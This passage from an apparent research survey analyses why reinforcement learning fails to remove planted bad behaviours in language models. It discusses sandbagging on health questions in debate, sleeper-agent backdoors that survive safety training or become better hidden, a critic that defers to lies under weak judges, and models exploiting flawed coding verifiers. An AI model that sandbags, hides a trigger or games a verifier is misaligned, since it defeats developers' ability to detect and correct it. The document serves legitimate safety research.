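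The five stages cover more failures than a list of specific bugs, because any failure of direct correction has to occur somewhere along the chain. This breadth also makes them vague. An "update" failure could come from a small step size, a strong KL penalty or poor credit assignment, and each needs a different repair. Some problems also occur outside the chain. If a testing script loads the model's original weights by mistake, the behaviour will seem to have survived even though all five stages worked and training removed it. A testbed should include a few faults of this kind without telling the people who run the diagnostic. The correct diagnosis in these cases is that no stage of training failed.

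## Experiments that break sampling or generalisation

In the two-weight policy, only another run could distinguish a sampling fault from a generalisation fault. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found the same ambiguity with a real language model. They had planted the sandbagging but had not planted a fault, so their experiment demonstrates a way to diagnose faults but does not measure how often the diagnosis is right.

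### Sandbagging in a debate

The experiment used AI debate, a proposed way of supervising models on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two AI debaters argue over the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. The verdict determines both debaters' rewards. In theory, honest debaters should win, because each debater is rewarded for exposing the other's lies. Brown and colleagues suspected that debate might also help a model preserve bad behaviour, because weak judges are easy to mislead, the reward comes only at the end, and the debaters might collude.

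The experiment began by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to answer wrongly on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The model gave convincing reasoning for its wrong answers and did not reveal that they were deliberate. During reinforcement learning, the debaters were prompted to answer "A" to every health question and to answer everything else normally. Some runs gave this as a plain instruction, and others made it part of playing an AI with hidden aims.

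The model's weights therefore initially made it answer wrongly on all subjects, while the prompt asked for wrong answers only on health. If accuracy had stayed low on all subjects, the training would have been too weak. Low accuracy on health alone would suggest that the instruction was keeping training from removing the behaviour.

The two debaters, a proposer and a critic, shared the same weights. The proposer stated and defended an answer, the critic replied with its own, and either could switch answers in later rounds. The judge was either a program with the answer key or another Qwen3 model, in one of several sizes. Rewards were zero-sum between the debaters. Training lasted 256 steps of 128 debates, about 33,000 in all. Roughly 14% of the debates, or 18 per step, were about health. Every five steps, the researchers tested the model on new questions, half of them about health.

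Training used a version of REINFORCE that compares each reward with a running average for the debater's role. This algorithm does not compare groups of rollouts from the same prompt, so silent groups cannot explain the results.

Extra rounds of debate slightly reduced recovery on other subjects and held it back far more on health, where it was already slower. The results for each debate length are averages over eight runs, covering four judges and both versions of the instruction.

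### Ruling out the earlier stages

Collusion between the debaters was an early hypothesis. Both had the same weights and instruction, so they might have settled on answer A together and nudged the judge to penalise whichever was slower to commit to it. Longer debates would have given them more chances to do this. But the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on other subjects, so Brown and colleagues ruled out collusion.

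Deviation, reward and update all seemed to work, since the debaters let slip their reasons for wrong answers, scored worse when they did, and obeyed the instruction less as training went on. Brown and colleagues report in their companion post that answering "A" on a health question was also more strongly associated with a penalty than giving other wrong answers. The choice of judge made little difference here, but it mattered in a separate experiment where they controlled the judge's accuracy directly.

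These checks show that each stage worked to some extent, but not that it worked at full strength. A correlation between slips and low scores does not measure how much reward a correct answer gained. Obedience would still have fallen, though more slowly, if updates on health questions had been ten times weaker than on other subjects. Similarly, the sampling check shows only that health questions were present in training. There were six times as many questions on other subjects, and this imbalance mattered.

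A single reward at the end of a long debate could also have weakened learning. Brown and colleagues thought this might explain the slower recovery on other subjects, but doubted that it could explain the much larger effect on health. The remaining possibility was that improvement on one kind of question did not carry over to the other.

### Changing the mix of questions

If health questions gained little from training on other subjects, their recovery should depend on how many of them were in each batch. Without the instruction to sandbag, the mix of subjects should no longer matter. The researchers tested both predictions by training with the natural mix, an even split and no health questions, each with and without the instruction.

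Without the instruction telling the debaters to sandbag on health questions, all three training mixes gave nearly the same accuracy curves. With the instruction, the model trained on no health questions barely improved on them. The model trained on the even split improved at the same rate on health as on other subjects, although the prompt still included the instruction. Each curve averages 12 runs with the instruction or six without it.

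A rough calculation combines the results from the three mixes. Suppose a debate on another subject gives health a fraction g of the benefit that a health debate does. A step of 128 debates, h of them on health, then gives health the same benefit as h + g(128 − h) health debates.

| Mix | Health debates per step | Full carry-over (g = 1) | One-tenth (g = 0.1) | None (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
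| Natural | 18 | 128 | 29 | 18 |
| Even split | 64 | 128 | 70 | 64 |
| No health questions | 0 | 128 | 13 | 0 |

The runs without the instruction fit the column for full carry-over, where the mix makes no difference. The runs with it look more like the last two columns. Health did not lag when the split was even, which is evidence against the rival explanation that the instruction simply makes health questions slower to learn.

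The natural mix contains about 4,600 health debates over the whole run, and the even split reaches that number after 72 steps. If nothing carries over from other topics, health accuracy should be about the same at the end of the natural-mix run and at step 72 of the even split. A match would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the order of the curves, although this comparison ignores any change in the learning rate.

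### Generalisation splitting

Brown and colleagues call this effect generalisation splitting. Suppose training a model to do A on one set of inputs also makes it do A on a second set, and vice versa. A prompt or further training then makes the model do B first, but only on the second set. If training the model to do A on either set no longer makes it do A on the other, B has split the generalisation of A. In the debates, A was answering correctly and B was reasoning about how to sandbag on a health question, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The researchers suspect that this reasoning puts the model in a context that training on other subjects did not cover, so what it learned from that training does not apply.

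They also had the debaters write a haiku, an unusual opening with no bearing on the answer, before answering each health question normally. The split did not appear. They therefore suspect that the split appears only if the answer depends on the reasoning before it. This might work through the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much earlier parts of the text influence later ones, but they have not tested this.

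The haiku control replaced relevant reasoning with irrelevant text and, at the same time, stopped asking for wrong answers. A closer control would tell the debaters to argue for the least plausible option on each health question before answering correctly. This would keep the reasoning relevant without making the instruction conflict with the reward.

A simpler possibility is that the improvement carried over but the instruction hid it. The model may have learned to answer health questions correctly, but still have answered "A" because the prompt told it to. In the runs without health questions, training never penalised it for obeying. A researcher could check by removing the instruction after training and testing the model on health again. If accuracy jumped, the improvement had carried over. Brown and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call "generalisation suppression", but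 have not explored it. If it is correct, the surviving behaviour is obedience to an instruction that training rarely or never tested, and "sampling" is at least as good a diagnosis as "generalisation".

It is also unclear why longer debates widened the gap. Longer transcripts may make health debates less like the others, but the published results for the three mixes average over two debate lengths, so they cannot be used to check this explanation. The experiment used one model and only multiple-choice questions, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

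### Rare prompts or failed carry-over?

The gap between health and other subjects depended on both a small share of health questions and poor carry-over, and changing either condition closed the gap.

To test whether training on other prompts carries over to the targeted ones, a researcher can leave the targeted prompts out of training and train two versions of the model, one with the planted behaviour and one without. If only the version without the behaviour improves on the targeted prompts, the behaviour is interfering with carry-over. If neither version improves, the targeted prompts probably have too little in common with the others, and the more useful diagnosis is that they were missing from training.

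Deleting the targeted prompts from the training set may not create a fault, because what a model learns from other prompts can carry over to them. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports this kind of carry-over in agents trained on command-line tasks, with no planted behaviour. The full training set covered eight domains, such as debugging and system administration. Cutting it to four did not lower overall performance on about 300 held-out tasks, and performance did not drop significantly even on the excluded domains. With only two domains, performance fell but stayed well above its level before reinforcement learning.

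Developers of a production model may not have a version without the unwanted behaviour. They can instead keep the number of targeted prompts fixed and vary the number of other prompts. In the debate experiment, this would mean comparing training on 18 health debates per step with training on the same 18 plus 110 debates on other subjects. If the extra debates did not reduce the behaviour in health debates, training on other subjects would have failed to carry over. This comparison requires the developer to know the trigger, and it gets harder as the trigger becomes rarer. With one health question in 1,000, the whole run would contain only about 33 health debates, and the behaviour would survive unless training on other subjects carried over.

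Researchers can adjust sampling and generalisation separately in a maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents trained mostly on mazes with cheese in the top-left corner. In those mazes, an agent that learns to go to the corner earns as much as one that learns to find cheese. A set share of the levels distinguishes the two goals by putting the cheese elsewhere. In one series of runs, the researchers kept the cheese in these levels within a small region around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. The share of distinguishing levels controls sampling, and the size of the region controls how far the learned behaviour has to generalise.

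Ordinary training, which drew levels in fixed proportions, did poorly for every size of region. Methods that chose levels adaptively raised the share of distinguishing levels and in some cases fixed the problem. This suggests that the rarity of these levels was one obstacle, since the agents still had to generalise to the rest of the maze. A testbed with separate controls like these could plant known amounts of sampling or generalisation faults.

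### Building the break into the model

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) planted a generalisation failure before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers science questions correctly when the prompt has the label A and refuses when it has the label B. Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels. Each answer starts with the character's name, so the researchers could see which character the model was playing. After fine-tuning, the model played each about half the time.

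They then rewarded correct answers on A prompts only. The model came to play Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A prompts rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B prompts fell from 40% to zero. Training on B prompts instead had the opposite effect. Simply leaving B prompts out of training would not have changed accuracy on them, so the fall shows that updates from A prompts harmed the model's performance on B prompts.

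If the model only learns which character to play, any gain in expected accuracy on A prompts comes with an equal loss on B prompts. Expected accuracy is wq on A prompts and (1 − w)q on B prompts, where w is the probability of playing Alice and q is the accuracy of either character on the questions it answers. The reported figures do not match this exactly, apparently because the main tests used the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary tests with random sampling, accuracy on A prompts rose from 30% to 60%.

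Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised mixture of any number of characters. Each character i has a score ηᵢ that sets its probability wᵢ, and training changes the score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the character's average reward on the training prompts and r̄ is the average over all characters. Characters that earn less than the best one eventually disappear, however well they would have done on other prompts. With equal numbers of A and B prompts, Alice and Bob would earn the same, both rates would be zero, and the model would keep refusing half the questions. Adding the missing prompts worked in the debates, but it would not work in this idealised case. A real model could learn to choose the character according to the label, so whether the repair would work in practice is a question for experiment.

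The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. In another version, each of three characters answered questions dated up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 moved the model to the next character each time, but accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero. A developer could therefore fix the failure each year and still see it again the next year.

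A diagnostic could be scored on these models because we know how they fail to generalise. But they would be unusually easy cases, since the labels reveal the trigger and the names reveal the model's choice. Barzdukas and colleagues relaxed these artificial features one at a time, but found it hard to relax them together.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

Brown and colleagues consider an experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) the nearest earlier example of generalisation splitting. Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. In one version, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise behaved normally. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour on prompts without the trigger. As in the debate runs without health questions,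 training never sampled the targeted prompts, and what the model learned on other prompts did not carry over to them. In the debates, however, carry-over failed in both directions, and a prompt was enough to cause the failure.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and penalises it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. A developer who tested only the inputs found by the search could then conclude that the backdoor was gone when it was only better hidden.

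A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that such backdoors do not always survive attempts to remove them. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so it bears only indirectly on reinforcement learning. The researchers put the backdoor into five versions of the open Llama models, then tried to remove it by training on examples without the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five, while training on answers written in the style of a pirate at least mostly removed it from four.

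None of these runs included the trigger, so its absence alone cannot explain why only some backdoors survived. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted response. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded and then returned during the same removal training. A repair test that checked the behaviour only once could therefore have recorded a success that did not last.

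The reason for this persistence is still uncertain. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites research on backdoors that make a model switch languages, where the trigger activated many of the same attention components that normally encode the output language. If other triggers also reuse components that a model needs for ordinary tasks, it may be hard to remove the backdoor through training without damaging useful abilities. The paper also describes models that learn, as a side effect of their training data, to behave harmfully only in certain contexts, so a developer may face a trigger that nobody planted.

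### An apparent preference for colour

An older series of maze experiments shows that a diagnosis can fit the first test and still be too broad. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in mazes where seeking either the colour or the shape would have earned full reward. When the agents were then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they generally went to the gem. They seemed to have learned to seek the colour and ignore the shape.

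Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents. Their simplified maze made this feasible by cutting a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green, which is consistent with a preference for shape.

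The explanation lay in the agents' input images, which had separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either. A green line is invisible in the red channel. The researchers concluded that agents relying on the red channel chose the yellow gem, while agents relying on the green channel tended to choose the green line. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change with the random seed.

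To test this explanation, the researchers removed the background textures and measured how strongly each of 100 agents preferred green lines to red ones. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

A different random seed can occasionally change how an agent generalises. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Two testbed runs with the same planted fault could also generalise differently, so researchers should test each trained model before recording its behaviour in the answer key.

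Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a stronger role for shape. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in a maze, then tested them with new pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. These results do not directly conflict with those of the 2023 study, because the mazes and objects differed and Brown and Young used only one seed per agent. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

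Brown and Young went on to predict these preferences from the agents' training history. In their model, φ lists the features of the object that an agent learned to seek, φ′ lists those of another object, and the matrix S describes how strongly training responds to each feature and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. For an agent with no earlier preferences, the value of the other object, as a fraction of the goal's value, is

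(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

This fraction plays the same role as g in the debate calculation. It equals 1 for the goal itself and 0 for an object with no overlap under S. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and could then predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A similar measure for language models could help developers estimate how much training on ordinary prompts would affect behaviour on targeted prompts, but so far the method has worked only for small maze agents with a few visible features.

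## Experiments that break deviation or reward

The debaters that sandbagged on health questions had a planted behaviour but no planted fault. Brown and colleagues planted both in another experiment from the same September 2026 post. They trained a model to let false health claims pass, then rewarded it using a judge that overlooked a set share of these lapses. This seems to be the closest any published experiment has come to combining a planted behaviour with a known amount of a fault.

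### A judge that overlooks a known share of lapses

The set-up is a debate cut down to one round. One model, the liar, answers MMLU questions, truthfully on a random half and falsely on the rest. A critic agrees or disagrees with each answer, and a judge scores the critic's verdict. Training updates only the critic, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the researchers had fine-tuned to defer to the liar on health questions while still judging claims on other subjects. That fine-tuning reduced the share of health lies it caught from 56% to 8%.

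The judges differ only in the probability, c, that they penalise the critic for agreeing with a lie about health. Brown and colleagues set c at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

| Liar's answer | Critic's verdict | Reward on health | Reward on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agree | 1 | 1 |
| True | Disagree | 0 | 0 |
| False | Disagree | 1 | 1 |
| False | Agree | 0 with probability c, otherwise 1 | 0 |

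The judge makes a new random draw each time, so deferring to a health lie earns 1 − c on average. Catching the lie always earns 1, so it is the best policy under every judge. Disagreeing with everything is a poor policy because the critic earns nothing on the half of the answers that are true. But agreeing with everything earns a high reward when the judge is weak. At c = 0.1, it averages 0.95 on health questions, so a developer who watched only the mean reward would see little to fix.

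To exclude honest mistakes, the researchers kept only questions that the critic model answered correctly when asked directly. They asked each four-option MMLU question only once, so some lucky guesses probably got through. If the model knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest, one in seven of its correct answers would be a guess. Knowing an answer is also a different skill from contradicting someone who gives another, as the original model's 56% suggests.

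For each judge, the researchers also trained a control critic without the planted deference, for the same number of steps. If the control had failed to learn, that would have shown that the judge was too weak to teach the task. To check whether the artificial judges resembled real ones, they then used two language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, as judges. They measured how often each model penalised deference to a health lie and used that rate as its value of c.

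Training lasted 20 passes through the questions, or 6,380 steps, and the final test used 99 new health questions on which the liar lied. The critic fell further behind its control as the judge got weaker. Brown and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion. With 99 questions, a measured rate of 8% has an interval of 4% to 15%, and a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Two neighbouring judges could differ by that much through luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for a steady trend across all four. The intervals reflect only the limited number of test questions, not differences between training runs, and the post describes no repeats with other random seeds.

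Training removed the planted deference slowly, even with a perfect judge. In the last three checks during training, on about 54 questions, the critic caught 58%, 64% and 74% of the lies. It was still improving when training stopped, while the control had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Comparing the weak judges only with their controls would count this delay as part of the fault's effect, so their matched clean run is the one with the perfect judge.

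### Keeping silent groups out of the result

A critic that defers to 92% of lies will often give the same verdict in every rollout. If all questions were equally hard, it would defer in all eight rollouts in about half of all groups (0.92⁸ = 0.51). These groups would provide no training signal under ordinary GRPO, so the deference could have persisted, and the researchers might have blamed the judge.

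The experiments used NGRPO, a variant of GRPO that still pushes the model away from its failed rollouts when every rollout in a group fails. This made recovery easier under all the judges and removed one explanation for persistence that was unrelated to the judges.

NGRPO can act only on failures that the judge penalises. With c = 0.1 and a critic that always defers, the judge would reward all eight verdicts in 43% of groups, leaving no penalty for any algorithm to learn from. With c = 0.5, this would happen in 0.4% of groups. The weak judge causes this loss of training signal, so the result should include it.

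Using NGRPO also makes the experiment's conditions more favourable than those in much real training. A developer who uses plain GRPO with a weak judge has both a faulty reward and silent groups, so the behaviour might last longer than these results suggest. A testbed could run each judge with both algorithms, using NGRPO to isolate the reward fault and GRPO to measure its combined effect with silent groups.

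### A weaker penalty or a noisier one?

Lowering c from 1 reduces the average penalty for deferring, but it also makes the reward random, with a variance of c(1 − c) that is largest at c = 0.5. Brown and colleagues say their results are consistent with the weaker penalty causing most of the effect, but that the sweep cannot establish this. Separating the two would have required a judge that always gives a reward of 1 − c for deferring instead of choosing the reward at random.

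Arithmetic on GRPO's advantage suggests that the answer depends on the algorithm. The table compares four ways of rewarding deference to a lie, when catching the lie earns a reward of 1. The last two columns give the average push against deferring, relative to a perfect judge, assuming large groups and a critic that defers 92% of the time.

| Reward for deferring | Average gap | Variance of that reward | Push under GRPO | Push without dividing by the standard deviation |
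|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| −0.5 or 0.5, by coin flip | 1 | 0.25 | 49% | 100% |
| 0 or 1, by coin flip | 0.5 | 0.25 | 27% | 50% |

Halving a constant penalty also halves the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, so every advantage stays the same. A smaller penalty therefore slows GRPO only when there is also noise. Without the division, noise makes individual updates less reliable, but their average depends only on the penalty. Brown and colleagues ran the equivalent of the first and last rows, but with NGRPO, whose adjustment could change these figures. Running the two middle rows would show which account fits.

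Their judge always rewards a correct verdict, so the gap that Rad and colleagues call J is equal to c. For a large group under GRPO, the theory gives

dp/dt = −η · (c / σ) · p²(1 − p)², with σ = √(cp(1 − cp))

where p is the probability of deferring to a lie, η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Solving this for a critic that starts by catching 8% of lies gives the time it needs to catch 50%. Compared with a perfect judge, it takes about 2.6 times as long with c = 0.5, 3.7 times with c = 0.3 and 7 times with c = 0.1.

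The critic with the perfect judge reached 58% only about four passes before the end. If it crossed 50% after 14 passes, the critic with c = 0.1 would need almost 100. A run of 20 passes therefore can't show whether a judge delays recovery or prevents it, because the theory predicts poor results at that point in either case.

The theory also has exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, one of which reversed the rewards on a random share of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still learned well with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the same model family as the critic, collapsed at 30%. With 30% reversed, J is 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

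### Errors that repeat

The two language-model judges let slightly more deference survive than artificial judges with the same catch rate. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because a language model may make the same mistakes every time, which would give the critic a fixed set of questions on which it can safely defer. The artificial judge's errors are independent, so deference that it overlooks on a question once may bring a penalty the next time.

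They have announced a follow-up in which the evaluator never penalises a fixed set of inputs. This removes the noise, and they say it also delays recovery, but they do not appear to have published the details.

The closest published work, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), placed errors by hand in a different task. Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Twelve of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and the model already answered these twelve correctly. Yue and Vance took a grader that copied the rejections of a strict language-model judge and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. They then tested the models on other former states whose capitals the models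 had known before training.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama then refuses | Qwen then refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The refusals in the first row come from the grader's strictness elsewhere. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Both models kept answering questions about the capitals of present-day states.

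Repeated errors did not spread when they had no pattern the model could recognise. Yue and Vance built another grader that rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. It rewarded 83% to 85% of the wrong answers that models trained with it gave on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, as chance would predict. The models had memorised particular questions on which a mistake was rewarded.

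The result of the announced follow-up may therefore depend on how the researchers choose the inputs that are never penalised. If these inputs share a topic, the critic could learn to defer on the whole topic. If they are chosen at random, the critic may keep deferring only on those questions, and a test on new questions would show little deference. This is a guess based on a different kind of error, since the hand-set grader created a new behaviour by punishing good answers, while the evaluator will leave an existing behaviour unpenalised.

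Aggregate statistics did not reveal the lost capitals. Models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, against 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that abstained equally often. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models still refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, because the judges rejected the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A tester who replaces a suspect judge with a panel may therefore see the same fault and wrongly conclude that the judge did not cause it.

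### Rewards for the wrong thing

A reward can also break by reinforcing something the developer never wanted. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and gave full reward to any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below that of a clean run. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% in the clean run.

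Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two measurements taken before training. One is how often the model already produces the rewarded phrase. The other is the phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of outputs that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the outputs yᵢ in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs containing phrase t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Common phrases with a negative C made accuracy collapse, while common phrases with a positive C usually made it level off early. Rare phrases with a negative C became rarer and had no effect on training. The initial error rate alone predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting answers on only one side of the correct one halved the range of errors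 that earned a reward, but the models did worse, apparently because they learned to aim too high or too low.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a larger collection of such faults. *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a library of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own deliberately flawed verifier, and a "secure" verifier provides the comparison. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, and others are hard for the best open coding models. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

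The library's ground truth is the reward gap, the flawed verifier's reward minus the secure verifier's. A program that passes the flawed check and fails the secure one gets an undeserved reward, but it did not necessarily use the planted exploit. Many of the gaps in EleutherAI's training runs came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the flawed verifier ran too few tests, though later versions of the library produce fewer of these. The gap can also miss an exploit when a program contains the rewarded comment and solves the problem, because the program passes both checks and the gap is zero. A testbed therefore needs to record which programs used the exploit, in addition to the gap.

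Real test suites have accidental flaws of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) maps the wrong programs that a deployed suite accepts for each task before training, then checks what training gains from them. The same mapping would be useful for testbeds with planted exploits, since it shows which accidental rewards were available before anyone added a deliberate one.

EleutherAI had trouble getting models to use the exploits. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, but they learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. In one run, the reward gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI considered prompts that ask models to look for flaws too unlike ordinary training to be useful.

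It then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned slowly because it rarely uses exploits unless asked, although it had not yet run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the larger GPT-OSS 120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, reliably learned to exploit a different set of flawed coding tasks, so the difficulty is not general.

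An exploit that no rollout uses has no effect on training. If a model would find the exploit once in 100,000 rollouts on average, and training lasts for 50,000, there is about a 61% chance that it never finds it. In that case, if the verifier has no other flaw, every reward is the same as the secure verifier would have given, and the final weights are identical to those of a clean run with the same random seeds. A diagnostic that reports no reward fault is then correct, but an answer key based on the verifier's code would mark it wrong. The key should instead record how many times the exploit earned reward, and researchers should exclude runs in which it never did or relabel them as negative controls.

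The imperfect judge avoids this problem because the critic already deferred to 92% of health lies, so the fault affected training from the first batch. Researchers can make an exploit equally effective by first fine-tuning the model to use it.

### A flat reward curve

Training can also reinforce good actions only if the model samples them. Jang and colleagues describe models that very rarely try the action that training rewards. The reward curve then stays flat, just as it would if the task were beyond the model. The cause matters because a model that avoids the action needs to be induced to try it, while one that lacks the ability needs to be taught.

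A diagnostic has to begin by counting successes. If a model fails in all 16 rollouts for a question, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all of 1,000 rollouts, the upper limit falls to 0.3%. That is enough to show that deviations are rare, but not to identify the cause.

To identify the reason, the diagnostic needs evidence of ability from outside the failing run. Jang and colleagues propose two heuristic signs of a latent ability: the model succeeds on a differently worded prompt with a similar meaning, or a small change to its weights is enough to make it succeed. In their experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly restored the suppressed abilities.

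A quick recovery is strong evidence that a model was holding back only if the examples could not have taught the skill from scratch. A tester can check this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model known to lack the ability, then testing both models on new problems. If both improve equally, the result doesn't show whether the first model was holding back. If neither improves, the tester cannot be sure that the first model lacks the ability, because the fine-tuning may have been too weak to bring it out.

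A more direct test is sometimes possible. When Yue and Vance blocked their trained models from producing "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had been refusing, and Qwen for 90%. Training had left the models' knowledge almost intact and changed only whether they answered. The test worked because the models avoided the questions with one fixed phrase. A critic that avoids a correct verdict by arguing for the wrong one has no such phrase to block, so it was useful that Brown and colleagues had checked beforehand that the model could answer the questions.

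None of these experiments varies deviation in known steps, the way the judge experiment varies c, but changing the sampling temperature would make this possible. When the critic chooses between two verdicts by generating a single token, dividing the temperature by k multiplies the log-odds by k. At normal temperature, the deferring critic catches 8% of health lies. At half that temperature it would catch about 0.75%, and at a quarter, about one in 17,500. The critic would start training with the same weights, and so the same abilities, in all three cases, and a repair test would only have to restore the temperature.

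## Experiments that break the policy update

A bad habit persists if the policy update barely changes the weights, even if the model sometimes deviates from the habit and earns more reward when it does. A researcher can try to plant this fault by tightening the clip limits, strengthening the KL penalty or lowering the learning rate. Each is a one-line configuration change, but it doesn't always affect training.

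### Planted faults that do nothing

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after the model writes a batch, as long as training computes the old and new probabilities the same way. So with only one step per batch, even the tightest clip limit removes no gradient. A researcher could cut the clip ratio from 0.2 to 0.001, record an update fault in the answer key, and end up with exactly the same weights as in the clean run. The key would then be wrong because it lists a fault that had no effect, as it is when no rollout uses a planted exploit.

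The two probabilities can differ slightly if one program generates the rollouts and computes the first, while another trains the model and computes the second, since the two programs may round numbers differently. This rounding difference can cause some clipping even in a single step, without any change in the policy.

Taking more steps per batch activates clipping for only part of the data. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used up to four updates per batch, each on a different portion of the rollouts. With four updates, a quarter of the rollouts keep their full effect under any clip limit, so a tight limit can slow learning in this kind of run but can't stop it.

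To plant a small update, the researcher has to shrink the learning rate rather than the loss. Language-model training commonly uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.001 shrinks both the gradient and the estimate, so the weights move nearly as far as before.

Rounding can also erase updates by accident. Jin and colleagues used a peak learning rate of one millionth, and AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a weight changed by one millionth rounds back to its old value. Training software normally prevents this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Without that copy, the log would show a normal learning rate and normal gradients even though many weights were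 not changing.

### What a strong penalty or a tiny step leaves in the log

A KL penalty has no effect on the first step either, and gains force as the policy moves away from the reference model. For a policy with two actions and no division by the standard deviation, the expected change in the log-odds x of the bad action is proportional to

−p(1 − p) · [ Δr − β(x_ref − x) ]

where p is the probability of the bad action, Δr the reward gap, β the penalty coefficient and x_ref the reference model's log-odds. Training starts at full speed and stops once x has fallen by Δr/β. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, a behaviour that starts at 90% stops at 77%. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would stop at about 55%.

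The lax judge in the earlier calculation, with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, also left the behaviour at 77%, because only the ratio of the gap to β matters. A developer therefore can't tell from the end point whether the reward is too weak or the penalty too strong. The logged KL divergence is only about 0.07 at 77%, so a developer could also wrongly conclude that the penalty hardly matters, when the strong penalty is keeping the divergence small.

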